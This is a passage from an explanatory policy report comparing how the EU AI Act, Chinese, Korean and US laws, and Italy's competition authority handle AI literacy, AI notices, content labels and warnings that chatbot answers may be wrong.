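The AI Act lists fines for many breaches but, as Cabral notes, none specifically for Article 4. Member states must set their own penalties, which may be fines, warnings or other measures, so the same failure can be punished more heavily in one country than in another. Some countries were late: the Dutch government did not open its draft implementing law, which includes the rules on sanctions, for public consultation until April 2026, according to a timeline by SAIG.

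The 2026 regulation created an exception for the largest providers. If the same company develops both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office now has sole power to supervise that system. The same applies to systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office may fine such a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including those with no fine of their own. In theory, OpenAI could therefore face a large fine for neglecting the AI literacy of its staff, but not of its users, because Article 4 doesn't require it to teach them. A separate company that only uses ChatGPT remains under national supervision.

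Such a fine is unlikely. *AI Literacy*, from the technology lawyers' society SCL, predicts that authorities will raise the literacy duty mainly when they are already investigating something else. The Commission thinks a penalty is more likely if someone can prove that poor training led to an incident. SCL also notes that anyone who detects a breach, including a customer, may complain to the authority. A bank customer who gets a false answer from a chatbot may therefore complain that the bank failed to train its staff, but not that it failed to explain the chatbot to its customers.

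### What the high-risk rules add

The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to requiring comprehension. Annex III lists some of these systems by purpose, including AI used to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams. High-risk systems also include AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts, which are covered by the laws listed in Annex I. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk.

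Article 13 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and "comprehensible to deployers". The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people. A recruiter could learn, for instance, that a screening tool is less accurate for applicants with foreign qualifications and examine those applications more carefully. These requirements are far more specific than the Chinese standard's requirement to state the "limitations of the service".

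Article 13 requires a provider's instructions to be comprehensible, but it does not require the provider to test them on recruiters or ensure that recruiters understand them. A recruiter may never open them.

Article 14 requires the provider to deliver the system so that the people supervising it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output when necessary. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. This is the closest the Act comes to naming overreliance. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

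A recruiter who knows about automation bias may still accept a bad ranking when tired, or may overcompensate by rejecting good rankings at random. The duty to enable correct interpretation is more useful than awareness of the bias if the system shows something about each case that helps the recruiter judge it. Experiments on training and interface design, rather than the wording of Article 14, can show which methods achieve this.

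All of these rules serve professionals. The job applicant does not receive the Article 13 instructions, because the Act defines instructions for use as information for the deployer. The provider's duties to the general public are mostly in Article 50, which covers AI notices and machine-readable marks.

The high-risk rules are also not yet in force. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for systems linked to products under Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The postponed rules include the training duties that the Commission cited when it proposed to drop the general literacy duty. If its proposal had passed with these dates, the Act would currently contain no binding duty to train anyone who works with AI.

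The high-risk rules will not apply to a recruitment tool that a provider puts on the market before December 2027, unless the provider significantly changes its design afterwards. If the tool is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

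## What do AI notices and content labels tell people?

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, while the high-risk rules were postponed. It places two duties on providers and two on deployers.

| Duty | Who owes it | What people must receive | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice, Article 50(1) | Provider of a system that interacts directly with people | The information that they are interacting with AI | The fact is obvious |
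| Machine-readable mark, Article 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates or alters audio, images, video or text | A hidden mark in the content and a means of detecting it | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input |
| Notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, Article 50(3) | Deployer | The information that such a system is operating | None outside crime-fighting |
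| Content label, Article 50(4) | Deployer | A disclosure that AI made or altered a deep fake, or a published text on a matter of public interest | For text, human review plus editorial responsibility; a lighter rule for evident art, fiction and satire |

All four duties also have exceptions for fighting crime. Under Article 50(5), people must receive the information in a clear and distinguishable form, no later than when they first interact with the system or encounter the content. The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

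Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026). They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what Article 50 means, but the Commission wrote them for the authorities that enforce it.

The duty on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation protects people's privacy more than it helps them judge outputs. A museum that uses cameras to sort its visitors by age must tell them so, but the AI Act does not require it to explain why. The other three duties determine what people learn about chatbots and AI content.

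### What an AI notice has to contain

Providers must give an AI notice when their system has a two-way exchange with people. This covers chatbots, voice assistants, AI companions and robotic pets, but not spam filters, recommender systems or translation tools. If a customer service employee drafts a reply with AI, then properly reviews and sends it, the customer does not have to be told that AI was involved. An AI agent that books a table or negotiates a contract must disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting.

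The European Commission writes in paragraph 28 of the guidelines that the notice should enable people to make informed decisions about a system's outputs, avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. This is close to what researchers call appropriate reliance. But paragraph 35 requires the provider to tell people only that they are dealing with an AI and not a human. One of the suggested wordings is "You are interacting with an AI system".

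Suppose a traveller phones an insurer, and a voice assistant says it is an AI before explaining whether the policy covers a cancelled flight. The traveller knows that no employee is speaking, but not how often the assistant gets such questions wrong, whether it has used the right policy, or whether this answer is correct. The notice may still raise or lower the traveller's trust in the assistant, depending on what they already believe about AI. Someone who thinks that computers don't make mistakes might trust the answer more.

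Paragraph 38 lists disclosures that are not enough on their own:

- a statement that appears only in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation
- a machine-readable mark that users cannot perceive
- an ambiguous signal, such as the word "assistant", or a human-like figure that may mislead people
- a general statement that services on a website use AI
- a technical description, such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models)

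The objection to the technical description is that it does not explain the "function or implications of the system for the user" or its artificial origin. The objection is good, but the suggested wording does not explain any implications either. It only replaces a technical term with one that most people know.

### Reminders and banner blindness

The European Commission says in its guidelines that one prominent notice before a person's first interaction is likely to be enough in most cases. It also advises providers to suit their notices to the context, partly to prevent "banner blindness", people's habit of ignoring messages they see all the time.

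Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier situations. These include conversations with children, older people and people with disabilities, long or immersive exchanges in which users may be distressed, and conversations with AI companions to which users may become attached. They also include financial, legal and health advice, because people are more likely to be misled there. But repeating the notice may teach users to ignore it in the settings where they most need to pay attention to it. The guidelines set no interval and leave providers to decide how often to repeat it.

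A reminder in a health chat only repeats that the adviser is AI. A duty to warn users that the advice may be wrong would have to come from another rule.

The guidelines also require disclosure whenever a user asks whether they are talking to AI, or when the conversation suggests they are confused about it. This is probably the most useful kind of AI notice, because it answers a question the person actually has.

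### When is it obvious that something is AI?

A provider can omit the notice if it would be obvious to an average person that they are interacting with AI. The European Commission bases this standard on the "average consumer" in EU consumer law, but adapts it to each system's audience. The provider first identifies the system's likely users, including people it did not target. It then considers how informed and attentive an average member of that audience is, given their digital and AI literacy and social, cultural and linguistic factors. If children, older people or people with disabilities are likely users, the provider must expect less knowledge and attention.

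The exception is narrow, because there must be "almost no doubt left" in the average person's mind that they are dealing with AI. Knowing that chatbots exist does not mean that people recognise one. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a diagnostic tool for trained doctors, but a chatbot on a public help desk does not. A provider also cannot rely on the exception if the general public, including vulnerable people, can use the system and may find it less obvious that it is AI. On that reading, even ChatGPT probably needs a notice, although most of its users went there because it is AI.

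AI notices are most informative on phone calls, in emails from AI agents and on help desks, where people might expect a human. On a well-known chatbot, they mostly repeat what users already know.

Users' AI literacy affects whether they need a notice and how simple its wording should be. If users know little about AI, the provider must tell them more plainly that they are talking to an AI, but Article 50 does not require the provider to teach them anything else about AI.

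### Hidden marks and who can read them

Providers must put machine-readable marks on most of the audio, images, video and text that their AI systems generate. They must also make the marks detectable, because a hidden mark is useless if nobody can read it. The duty does not cover source code, single words or machine-to-machine messages.

Standard editing is exempt from marking. The European Commission counts grammar correction, noise reduction and AI translation among the exempt uses, but an AI summary needs a mark. A mistranslated dose could do as much harm as a bad summary, so the exemption makes sense only because the duty concerns where content comes from, not whether it is correct.

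Article 50(5) requires the information to reach people by their first exposure, but people cannot see the mark that carries it. The guidelines therefore treat "first exposure" as the moment when someone opens a detection tool to check the content. A person who never becomes suspicious learns nothing from the mark unless a platform detects it and displays a label.

Providers had to mark content from the start if their systems came onto the EU market on or after 2 August 2026. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). This extra time applied only to the marks, so older chatbots still had to display an AI notice from August. Providers do not have to mark content that their systems generated before August, so a great deal of AI content will stay unmarked.

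A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, start from the fact that no single marking technique yet meets all the legal requirements. For most images, audio and video, a provider that signs the code must use two layers:

- Digitally signed metadata, a tamper-evident note attached to the file, records that AI generated or altered the content.
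- An imperceptible watermark, embedded in the pixels or sound itself, is harder to separate from the content.

Plain text in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Providers usually create one by shifting the model's word choices into a pattern that software can detect. Short texts contain too few words for a reliable pattern, and the code exempts those under 200 tokens (the units in which language models process text), which is about 150 words according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). A chatbot's two-line answer about a tax deadline would therefore carry no mark.

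Signatories must offer their detection tools free of charge, although smaller providers may charge for very heavy use. They must generally give the public access to the tools for any content the public may see. But Bontcheva and colleagues make an exception for watermarks in plain text, because the detection results are less reliable and could mislead people. Providers may restrict the tools for these watermarks to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators, so an ordinary reader who wonders whether AI wrote an article may have no official way to find out. The code makes it optional to teach the public how to use detectors and interpret their results.

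Anyone who doesn't know which company's system produced a picture may also have to try several detectors. The code requires providers to make their watermark detection work together by 2 February 2027, according to Paul, Weiss. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Anthropic has explained how it will mark text written by its model Claude, and that experts have rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

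### Visible labels for deep fakes and public information

Deployers, rather than providers, must label deep fakes. The AI Act defines these as AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly, so a realistic depiction of a person who never lived can be a deep fake, while a depiction of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. An advertisement that uses AI to make a product look better than it is may also be one. Content can count as a deep fake if it would deceive the children or older people likely to see it, even if it would not deceive the average viewer.

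A private person who posts a deep fake on social media for personal reasons is not a deployer and has no duty to label it. A platform that only spreads other people's content is not a deployer either. The guidelines encourage platforms to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, separately requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks from deceptive content.

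Text needs a label only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user is not published, so it needs no label. The text that chatbot users rely on most directly therefore comes with an AI notice and perhaps a hidden watermark, but no content label.

A publisher can also omit the label if someone holds editorial responsibility for the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it. The review must be genuine and include at least fact-checking. The exception does not cover a publisher that only corrects the spelling or has a second AI system check the text. It also no longer applies if AI substantially changes the text after the editor has approved it.

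Bontcheva and colleagues say a label must display the letters "AI" and be recognisable without a click, for example in the top right corner of a picture. Videos need the label at the beginning, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals, since people may join late or share only a clip. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer. Deployers can use a free EU icon, which comes in three versions: "AI" alone, "AI generated" and "AI modified".

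The European Commission's AI Office tested icon designs on people in several member states. Designs with a clear word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear than those without one. The tests also covered trust and perceived authenticity, but the code gives no figures for any measure. It also mentions no test of whether the icon helped people tell true content from false, a separate question that experiments on labels have examined.

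By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 had signed the part on marking and 219 had signed the part on labelling. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the part on marking. Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, and Elon Musk's xAI were not on the list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50. They have to show by other means that their methods are good enough, and they can expect more questions from the authorities.

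### A true text and a false text with the same label

Suppose a town council votes to raise parking fees by 10%, and two local websites publish AI-written reports of the vote without human review. One gives the correct figure, but the other gives the increase as 100%. Both reports must carry a label, and both can use the same "AI generated" icon. The labels don't help a reader decide which report to believe.

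Suppose an editor at the first website checks the report against the council's minutes and takes responsibility for it. The website may then remove the label. A third website publishes an article by a careless human reporter who also writes 100%. That article needs no label because no AI was involved. A reader who treats the label as a sign of unreliability would be right about the second website and wrong about the third.

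The disclosure is meant to tell people that the content has an artificial origin. Bontcheva and colleagues write that it is "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content".

The exception for reviewed text indirectly links labels to accuracy. A label on a public-interest article often means that nobody has both checked the facts and accepted responsibility for the text. But readers can infer this only if they know about the exception, and the icon includes no explanation of it. Some publishers will also label articles they have checked, out of caution or openness. A missing label is even harder to interpret, since the article may be written by a human, written by AI and checked, or unlabelled in breach of the law.

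AI labels help people judge the truth of pictures more than the truth of text. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, many people shared an AI-generated image of a child trapped under rubble. A photograph is evidence because a camera recorded something in front of it, so a viewer who learns that AI made the picture loses that reason to believe the child was there. In contrast, whether a sentence about parking fees is true doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. The case for origin labels is therefore strongest for realistic images, video and audio, and weakest for chatbots' written answers.

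### China's visible and hidden labels

The CAC and three other government bodies issued China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory national standard on labelling methods. The rules are broader than the EU's in several respects, as the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* shows.

China's labelling rules require providers to add visible or audible labels to text, audio, images, video and virtual scenes when their service falls into certain categories in the country's earlier rules on synthetic content. A text label can appear at the beginning, middle or end of the text, or on the screen around it. Files that users download or copy must keep the label. Providers must also put a hidden label in each file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The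 labelling rules encourage watermarks but do not require them.

| Situation | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes an answer for one user | AI notice; hidden watermark if the text is long enough | Visible label in the text or on the screen, for the services covered |
| A private person posts a realistic AI video | No duty to label it | Must declare it and use the platform's labelling function |
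| A social network displays the video | Encouraged to preserve marks; the largest platforms must also reduce risks | Must check the metadata and label the video |
| A user wants a copy without a visible label | The AI Act does not require the provider to add one | Provider may supply it after making the user responsible for labelling, and must keep records for at least six months |

Chinese platforms must also indicate how certain they are that a post is AI-generated. If the metadata identifies the post as AI-generated, the platform states this as a fact. If only the user has declared it, the platform says that the post may be AI-generated. If the platform has only found traces of AI, it calls the post "suspected". This is more honest than using a single label for every case, but even a "suspected" label expresses doubt only about the post's origin, not about its content.

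Supporters of the rules sometimes blur the difference between whether AI made something and whether it is true. Geopolitechs quotes Wu Shenkuo of Beijing Normal University, who expects labels to help audiences tell truth from falsehood. In one case that preceded the rules, in March 2025, a man used an app to write a false story that a celebrity had gambled away a fortune, and it spread so widely that the police detained him for eight days. A label would have shown readers that AI wrote the story, but they would still have had to find out whether the celebrity had lost the money.

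### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer products or services based on generative AI must tell users so in advance and indicate that AI generated the output. They must make this especially clear when the output is hard to distinguish from reality. The maximum fine for failing to give the advance notice is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

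California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The act does not cover text, including a chatbot's written answers. A 2025 amendment delayed the act's start from January to 2 August 2026, when Article 50 began to apply, and gave large online platforms separate duties from 2027.

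California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. The operator must clearly notify users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake it for a human. It must also remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas the EU leaves enforcement of Article 50 mainly to public authorities.

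None of these three laws makes the notice or label depend on whether an answer is correct.

### How much AI content carries a mark or label

Before the EU duties applied, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image generators for *Missing the Mark* (2025). Only 38% had adequate machine-readable marks, and only 18% had visible labels for deep fakes. These figures do not cover chatbots or voice systems.

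Later in 2025, staff at Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on large social platforms. The platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. For a hidden mark to produce a label that viewers can see, the generator must add the mark, the mark must survive the upload, and the platform must read it and display the label. Article 50 of the AI Act now requires generators to add the mark and sets standards for its durability, but the Act does not require platforms to read it and display a label.

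Both audits measured voluntary practice in the EU, and the rates may have risen since August 2026. Even so, they show that a missing label can be weak evidence that a post is not AI-generated. Suppose 20 of 100 posts in a person's feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels 30% of those and none of the others. The person sees 6 labelled posts and 94 unlabelled ones, 14 of which are AI-generated. The missing label lowers the chance that a post is AI-generated only from 20% to about 15%.

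## When must a provider warn that its answers may be wrong?

Article 50 of the AI Act requires a chatbot's provider to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but not that its answers may be wrong. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, has used consumer protection law to get three companies to warn users about errors. *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, by the law firm BDK Advokati (2025), points out that the AI Act would not have required two of these companies to mention hallucinations. US federal regulators have mostly acted against companies that exaggerated how accurate their AI was. New York's legislature passed a bill requiring an error warning on every generative AI system, but the governor vetoed it in November 2026.

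### When silence becomes a misleading omission

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits businesses from misleading consumers, and Italy has written it into Articles 20 to 22 of its Consumer Code. A business can mislead people by what it leaves out. To show a misleading omission, an authority must establish that:

- the business withheld material information, meaning information that the average consumer needs in the circumstances to make an informed transactional decision
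- the omission was likely to lead that consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made

A business also withholds information by hiding it, wording it unclearly or providing it too late. The authority does not have to find a customer who was misled, because the test concerns the average consumer. In a 2024 case about an Italian lender, Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair even the average consumer's decisions.

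A transactional decision usually involves buying something or paying for it, but most people use chatbots for free. In its complaint against Nova AI, Italy's competition authority (AGCM) said that choosing one chatbot over its competitors is a transactional decision even if the user pays nothing. *Delibera 80/26/CONS* (2026), a resolution of Italy's communications regulator (AGCOM), quotes the complaint. According to BDK Advokati, the AGCM relied on several Italian court rulings that had applied the Consumer Code to free goods and services.

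The AGCM therefore argues that people who do not know that a chatbot invents things choose it in the mistaken belief that they can fully rely on it. It adds that they may then make further decisions about their health, money or legal position in the same belief. This second point is close to what researchers call overreliance, although the legal test is mainly about the choice of service.

The weakness in the argument is that every language model hallucinates, so learning that DeepSeek can be wrong may help people decide whether to use a chatbot at all, but not which one to use. The same warning would be true of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, despite their very different error rates. To choose between them, consumers would need error rates they could compare, which the AGCM did not ask for.

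### DeepSeek and "for reference only"

The AGCM opened its first case on 2 April 2025, against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a free chatbot. AGCOM's *Delibera N. 273/25/CONS* (2025) quotes the complaint. The only notice in the chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only", which appeared in English even when the question and answer were in Italian. The AGCM considered it too generic to tell the average consumer that answers might be false or invented. The homepage, the registration page and the login page did not mention the risk.

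DeepSeek's terms of use said that answers might contain errors, but the terms were in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage and click a link to find them. The terms also told users to "recognize and use generative artificial intelligence technology scientifically and rationally". This closely resembles the wording of Article 10 of China's 2023 Measures, but Article 10 requires providers to guide users in doing this, while DeepSeek's terms made it the users' own responsibility.

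DeepSeek replied that no AI company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations. It said it was already reducing them by improving its training data and letting its models use outside sources. It also considered its users sufficiently informed, because it displayed "for reference only" under the input box and within answers on sensitive subjects.

In its commitments, DeepSeek (2025) nevertheless promised several changes for Italian users:

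- A permanent banner under the input box tells users that AI generates the content and that they should always check the answers, which may contain inaccuracies. It appears in Italian when the user writes in Italian.
- The registration page displays the same warning above the button that creates an account.
- Answers on sensitive subjects, such as medicine, law and finance, end with a further message telling users to check their accuracy.
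- The terms of use appear in Italian for users in Italy, and the permanent banner links to them.

The warning on sensitive answers depends on what the user has asked. Someone who asks about a drug dose, for example, sees a reminder at the end of the answer, when they might act on it. But the message is fixed and appears under right and wrong answers alike.

DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations. It would filter poor-quality material out of its training data, then train the model on specially written questions and answers and penalise invented content. The finished chatbot would be able to search the web and prioritise authoritative sources. DeepSeek said it had already taken several of these measures. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) noted that the company only has to report that it has carried out the measures, not show that its error rate has fallen. The commitment is therefore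 a duty of means, like the accuracy duty in China's Measures.

AGCM (2025) accepted the whole package on 16 December 2025. It found the permanent banner effective because of its wording, language, visual prominence and link to the terms, and particularly approved of the word "always" and the explicit mention of inaccuracies. It considered the warnings enough to resolve the complaint and the promise to reduce hallucinations a welcome addition. This order of priorities is odd for users who never read the banner, since fewer hallucinations would help them more.

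The AGCM closed the case without finding an infringement or imposing a fine. The commitments are binding and have no end date. If DeepSeek breaks them, the AGCM can reopen the case and fine the company between €10,000 and €10 million. For repeated breaches, it can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days.

So no authority has decided that "for reference only" was unlawful, and the commitments do not bind other providers. But the decision suggests that the AGCM would probably object if another company offered a chatbot in Italy without a clear warning. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, also reads the decision as a clear indication of what the authority expects.

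### Mistral, Nova AI and users who already know

The two later cases raised a harder question: whether a company has to tell people something they may already know.

The AGCM examined the French company Mistral's chatbot, then called Le Chat, as it stood on 10 April 2025. It found no warning in the chat window or on the homepage, registration page or login page. Mistral's terms of service and help centre mentioned errors, but not in Italian, and users had to take several steps to find them. Mistral answered that it had not actively offered Le Chat in Italy until 29 May 2025, when it began a partnership with the telecoms company Iliad. It also argued that everyone knows AI systems can hallucinate, and that Le Chat's answers generally recommended checking where necessary.

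Nova AI, an app from the Turkish company ScaleUp, gives users access to several other companies' models. The AGCM complained that Nova AI had no warning about hallucinations, even in its terms. It also found that the app gave confusing information about which models users would get and what a paid subscription added. In its *Nova AI Chatbox/Informativa su "allucinazioni"*, ScaleUp argued that ChatGPT's popularity had taught people about the limits of AI. It added that its typical user knew more than most, since people who choose a platform with several models have at least some experience with the technology.

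The argument is legally serious. If the average consumer already knows that chatbots make mistakes, a provider that doesn't mention it has not withheld anything that consumer needs. The European Commission's guidelines on AI notices also adjust the "average person" standard to a system's audience. But a consumer who knows that AI "sometimes makes mistakes" may still expect one error in a thousand answers when the real figure is one in twenty. They may also forget about mistakes while reading a confidently worded answer about a tax deadline. And ScaleUp's argument applies poorly to an app that anyone can download and whose free version runs on a single basic model.

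The AGCM accepted Mistral's commitments on 17 February 2026 and Nova AI's on 21 April, again without finding an infringement, so it did not have to decide whether either company was right. Nova AI also agreed to make clear that it is only a single interface to other chatbots and does not combine or process their answers. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) announced all three outcomes on 30 April.

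| Service | Permanent warning in the chat window, translated | When it appears in Italian |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "AI-generated content. Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies" | The user writes in Italian |
| Le Chat, website | "Le Chat may make mistakes. Check the answers. Learn more" | The browser is set to Italian |
| Le Chat, app | "Possible errors in the answers. Learn more" | The app is set to Italian |
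| Nova AI | "AI answers may be inaccurate. Make sure you check the information is correct" | The user has an Italian IP address, at least in the app |

The warning on Mistral's website clearly invites users to verify its answers, but the one in its app does not, because the company shortened it to fit a phone screen. This difference matters because many people use chatbots on their phones. AGCM (2026) incorrectly stated that both warnings contained a clear invitation to verify the answers.

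The companies also disagreed about how to choose the warning's language. Mistral AI's *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni* rejects DeepSeek's method of following the language of the question, because Mistral wanted to process less personal data and to avoid an interface that keeps changing for people who write in several languages. An Italian whose browser is set to English will therefore see Le Chat's warning in English. The original complaint against DeepSeek was partly that its warning appeared in English.

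### Did anyone test the warnings?

The AGCM judged the warnings by their wording, language, colour, font and position, and concluded that consumers would now be able to make an informed choice about whether, when and how to use the services. Neither DeepSeek nor Mistral promised to test whether users notice or understand the warnings, and the AGCM did not require such tests.

DeepSeek came closest. It promised a report within 90 days proving that it had made the information on sensitive answers clearer, but it did not say how it would prove this, so a screenshot might be enough. Mistral promised larger type and stronger contrast, which should help people notice the warning, and showed pictures of the old and new versions. Neither the companies nor anyone else seems to have published a test on Italian users.

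Consumer law does not require such a test, but one would have been easy to run. DeepSeek could have shown the old notice to one random group of Italian users and the new banner to another, then asked both groups whether the chatbot might invent a court ruling. It could also have counted how many people in each group opened a source. Without such a comparison, the only support for calling the new banner "effective" is the authority's judgement.

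### Which regulator is responsible?

When a commercial practice spreads over the internet, the AGCM must ask the communications regulator, AGCOM, for an opinion. AGCOM, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) in Italy, refused to give one in all three cases because it considered itself responsible for the matter.

In AGCOM's view, DeepSeek works as a search engine. It searches the web, combines what it finds with its existing knowledge and returns a single answer. A recital of the AI Act mentions that AI systems can be used to provide search engines. AGCOM concluded that DeepSeek was an intermediary service under the DSA and reserved the right to act on any breaches of the DSA.

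In response, AGCM staff typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by the singer Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. DeepSeek also explained Pythagoras' theorem without searching the web. The AGCM added that web search was an optional function in DeepSeek. It also said that a search engine falls under the DSA only if it is an intermediary service, for example because it hosts other people's content. The AGCM saw no evidence that AGCOM had checked whether DeepSeek met this condition.

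AGCM argued that even if the DSA did apply, consumer law would still apply alongside it unless the two were incompatible. This argument is stronger than the one based on the experiment, which will become less convincing as chatbots search the web more often. But AGCM was ruling on its own powers, and AGCOM has not withdrawn its claim, so a provider in Italy may have to satisfy both regulators.

The United Kingdom has kept a similar ban on misleading omissions since leaving the EU. Since April 2025 its competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. A case like DeepSeek's could therefore cost a provider much more in the UK.

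### False claims of accuracy in the United States

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. A company must also have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before making it, so a company that advertises 98% accuracy needs to have evidence for that figure first.

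American law is less strict than Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, with providers that say nothing about accuracy. The FTC has generally not treated complete silence as deceptive unless the circumstances imply a false claim, for example that a product is fit for its ordinary use. But a half-truth can be deceptive, as when a company advertises a chatbot's medical knowledge and leaves out that it often gets doses wrong.

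The FTC's cases on AI accuracy concern things companies said:

- **Workado** sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that independent tests had found an accuracy of 53% on general text. The company may no longer make such claims without reliable evidence.
- **DoNotPay** called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. It paid $193,000 and had to notify past subscribers of the service's limitations.
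- **IntelliVision** claimed that its facial recognition software was among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. The FTC alleged in 2024 that it lacked the evidence.

DoNotPay's notice is the closest of these to an error warning, but it went to people who had already paid for the service.

A state case dealt more directly with hallucinations. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI tool that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Texas's attorney general thought the figure was probably inaccurate. Under a 2024 settlement, the company must explain what such a figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check it. A hospital can use this information to decide how much checking a summary needs, which it could not do from a general warning that summaries "may contain errors".

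Companies can easily get around all of these orders by no longer making precise claims. A vague promise of "helpful answers" is much harder to disprove than a figure like 98%, but it tells customers less. Broader cases may follow. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had violated their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults.

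### New York's vetoed warning

New York's legislature tried to require a warning directly, regardless of what a company had claimed. Bill A3411B passed on 9 March 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026). The final text, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have required the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice" on its user interface that the outputs may be inaccurate.

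The duty would have applied not only to developers of large models but also to other companies that used them. A shop that licensed a model for a customer service chatbot on its website could have counted as a licensee or an operator. The bill set no minimum number of users, and covered images, video and audio as well as text. It did not specify the notice's size, position or language, so an English notice might have been enough for someone chatting in Spanish, although the AGCM had objected to the equivalent in Italy.

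A company that failed to display the notice would have faced a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per user, or up to $10 million for a chatbot with 10,000 users. The law would have taken effect 90 days after enactment.

The New York State Senate's page about the bill still describes an earlier, more ambitious version, with a notice "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise the user" that outputs may be inaccurate. Under that wording, an authority could have asked whether the notice was likely to inform people and keep informing them over time. A line of grey text that users stop noticing after a week might have failed. The final text requires only that the notice be clear and conspicuous, which is easier to check but doesn't require that users learn anything from it.

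Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026. She supported consumer protections but objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She thought the bill might violate constitutional protections of free speech because it would have applied to artistic content that is not meant to be factual. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill on similar grounds.

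The objection about art is fair. A notice that a picture of a dragon may be inaccurate makes little sense, and pointless warnings may teach people to ignore useful ones. But the sponsors proposed the bill because Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both sponsors, in 2024. A constituent who asked about these lawmakers would not have known that the allegations were false.

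The veto changes little for users of ChatGPT, which already displays a warning. It matters more for services such as Grok, which Campbell says has a warning in its terms but not on the screen where users type. Clyde Vanel, one of the bill's sponsors, hopes to agree on a compromise with the governor's office in 2027.

### When may a US state compel a warning?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech. Under this test, which few laws pass, the state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

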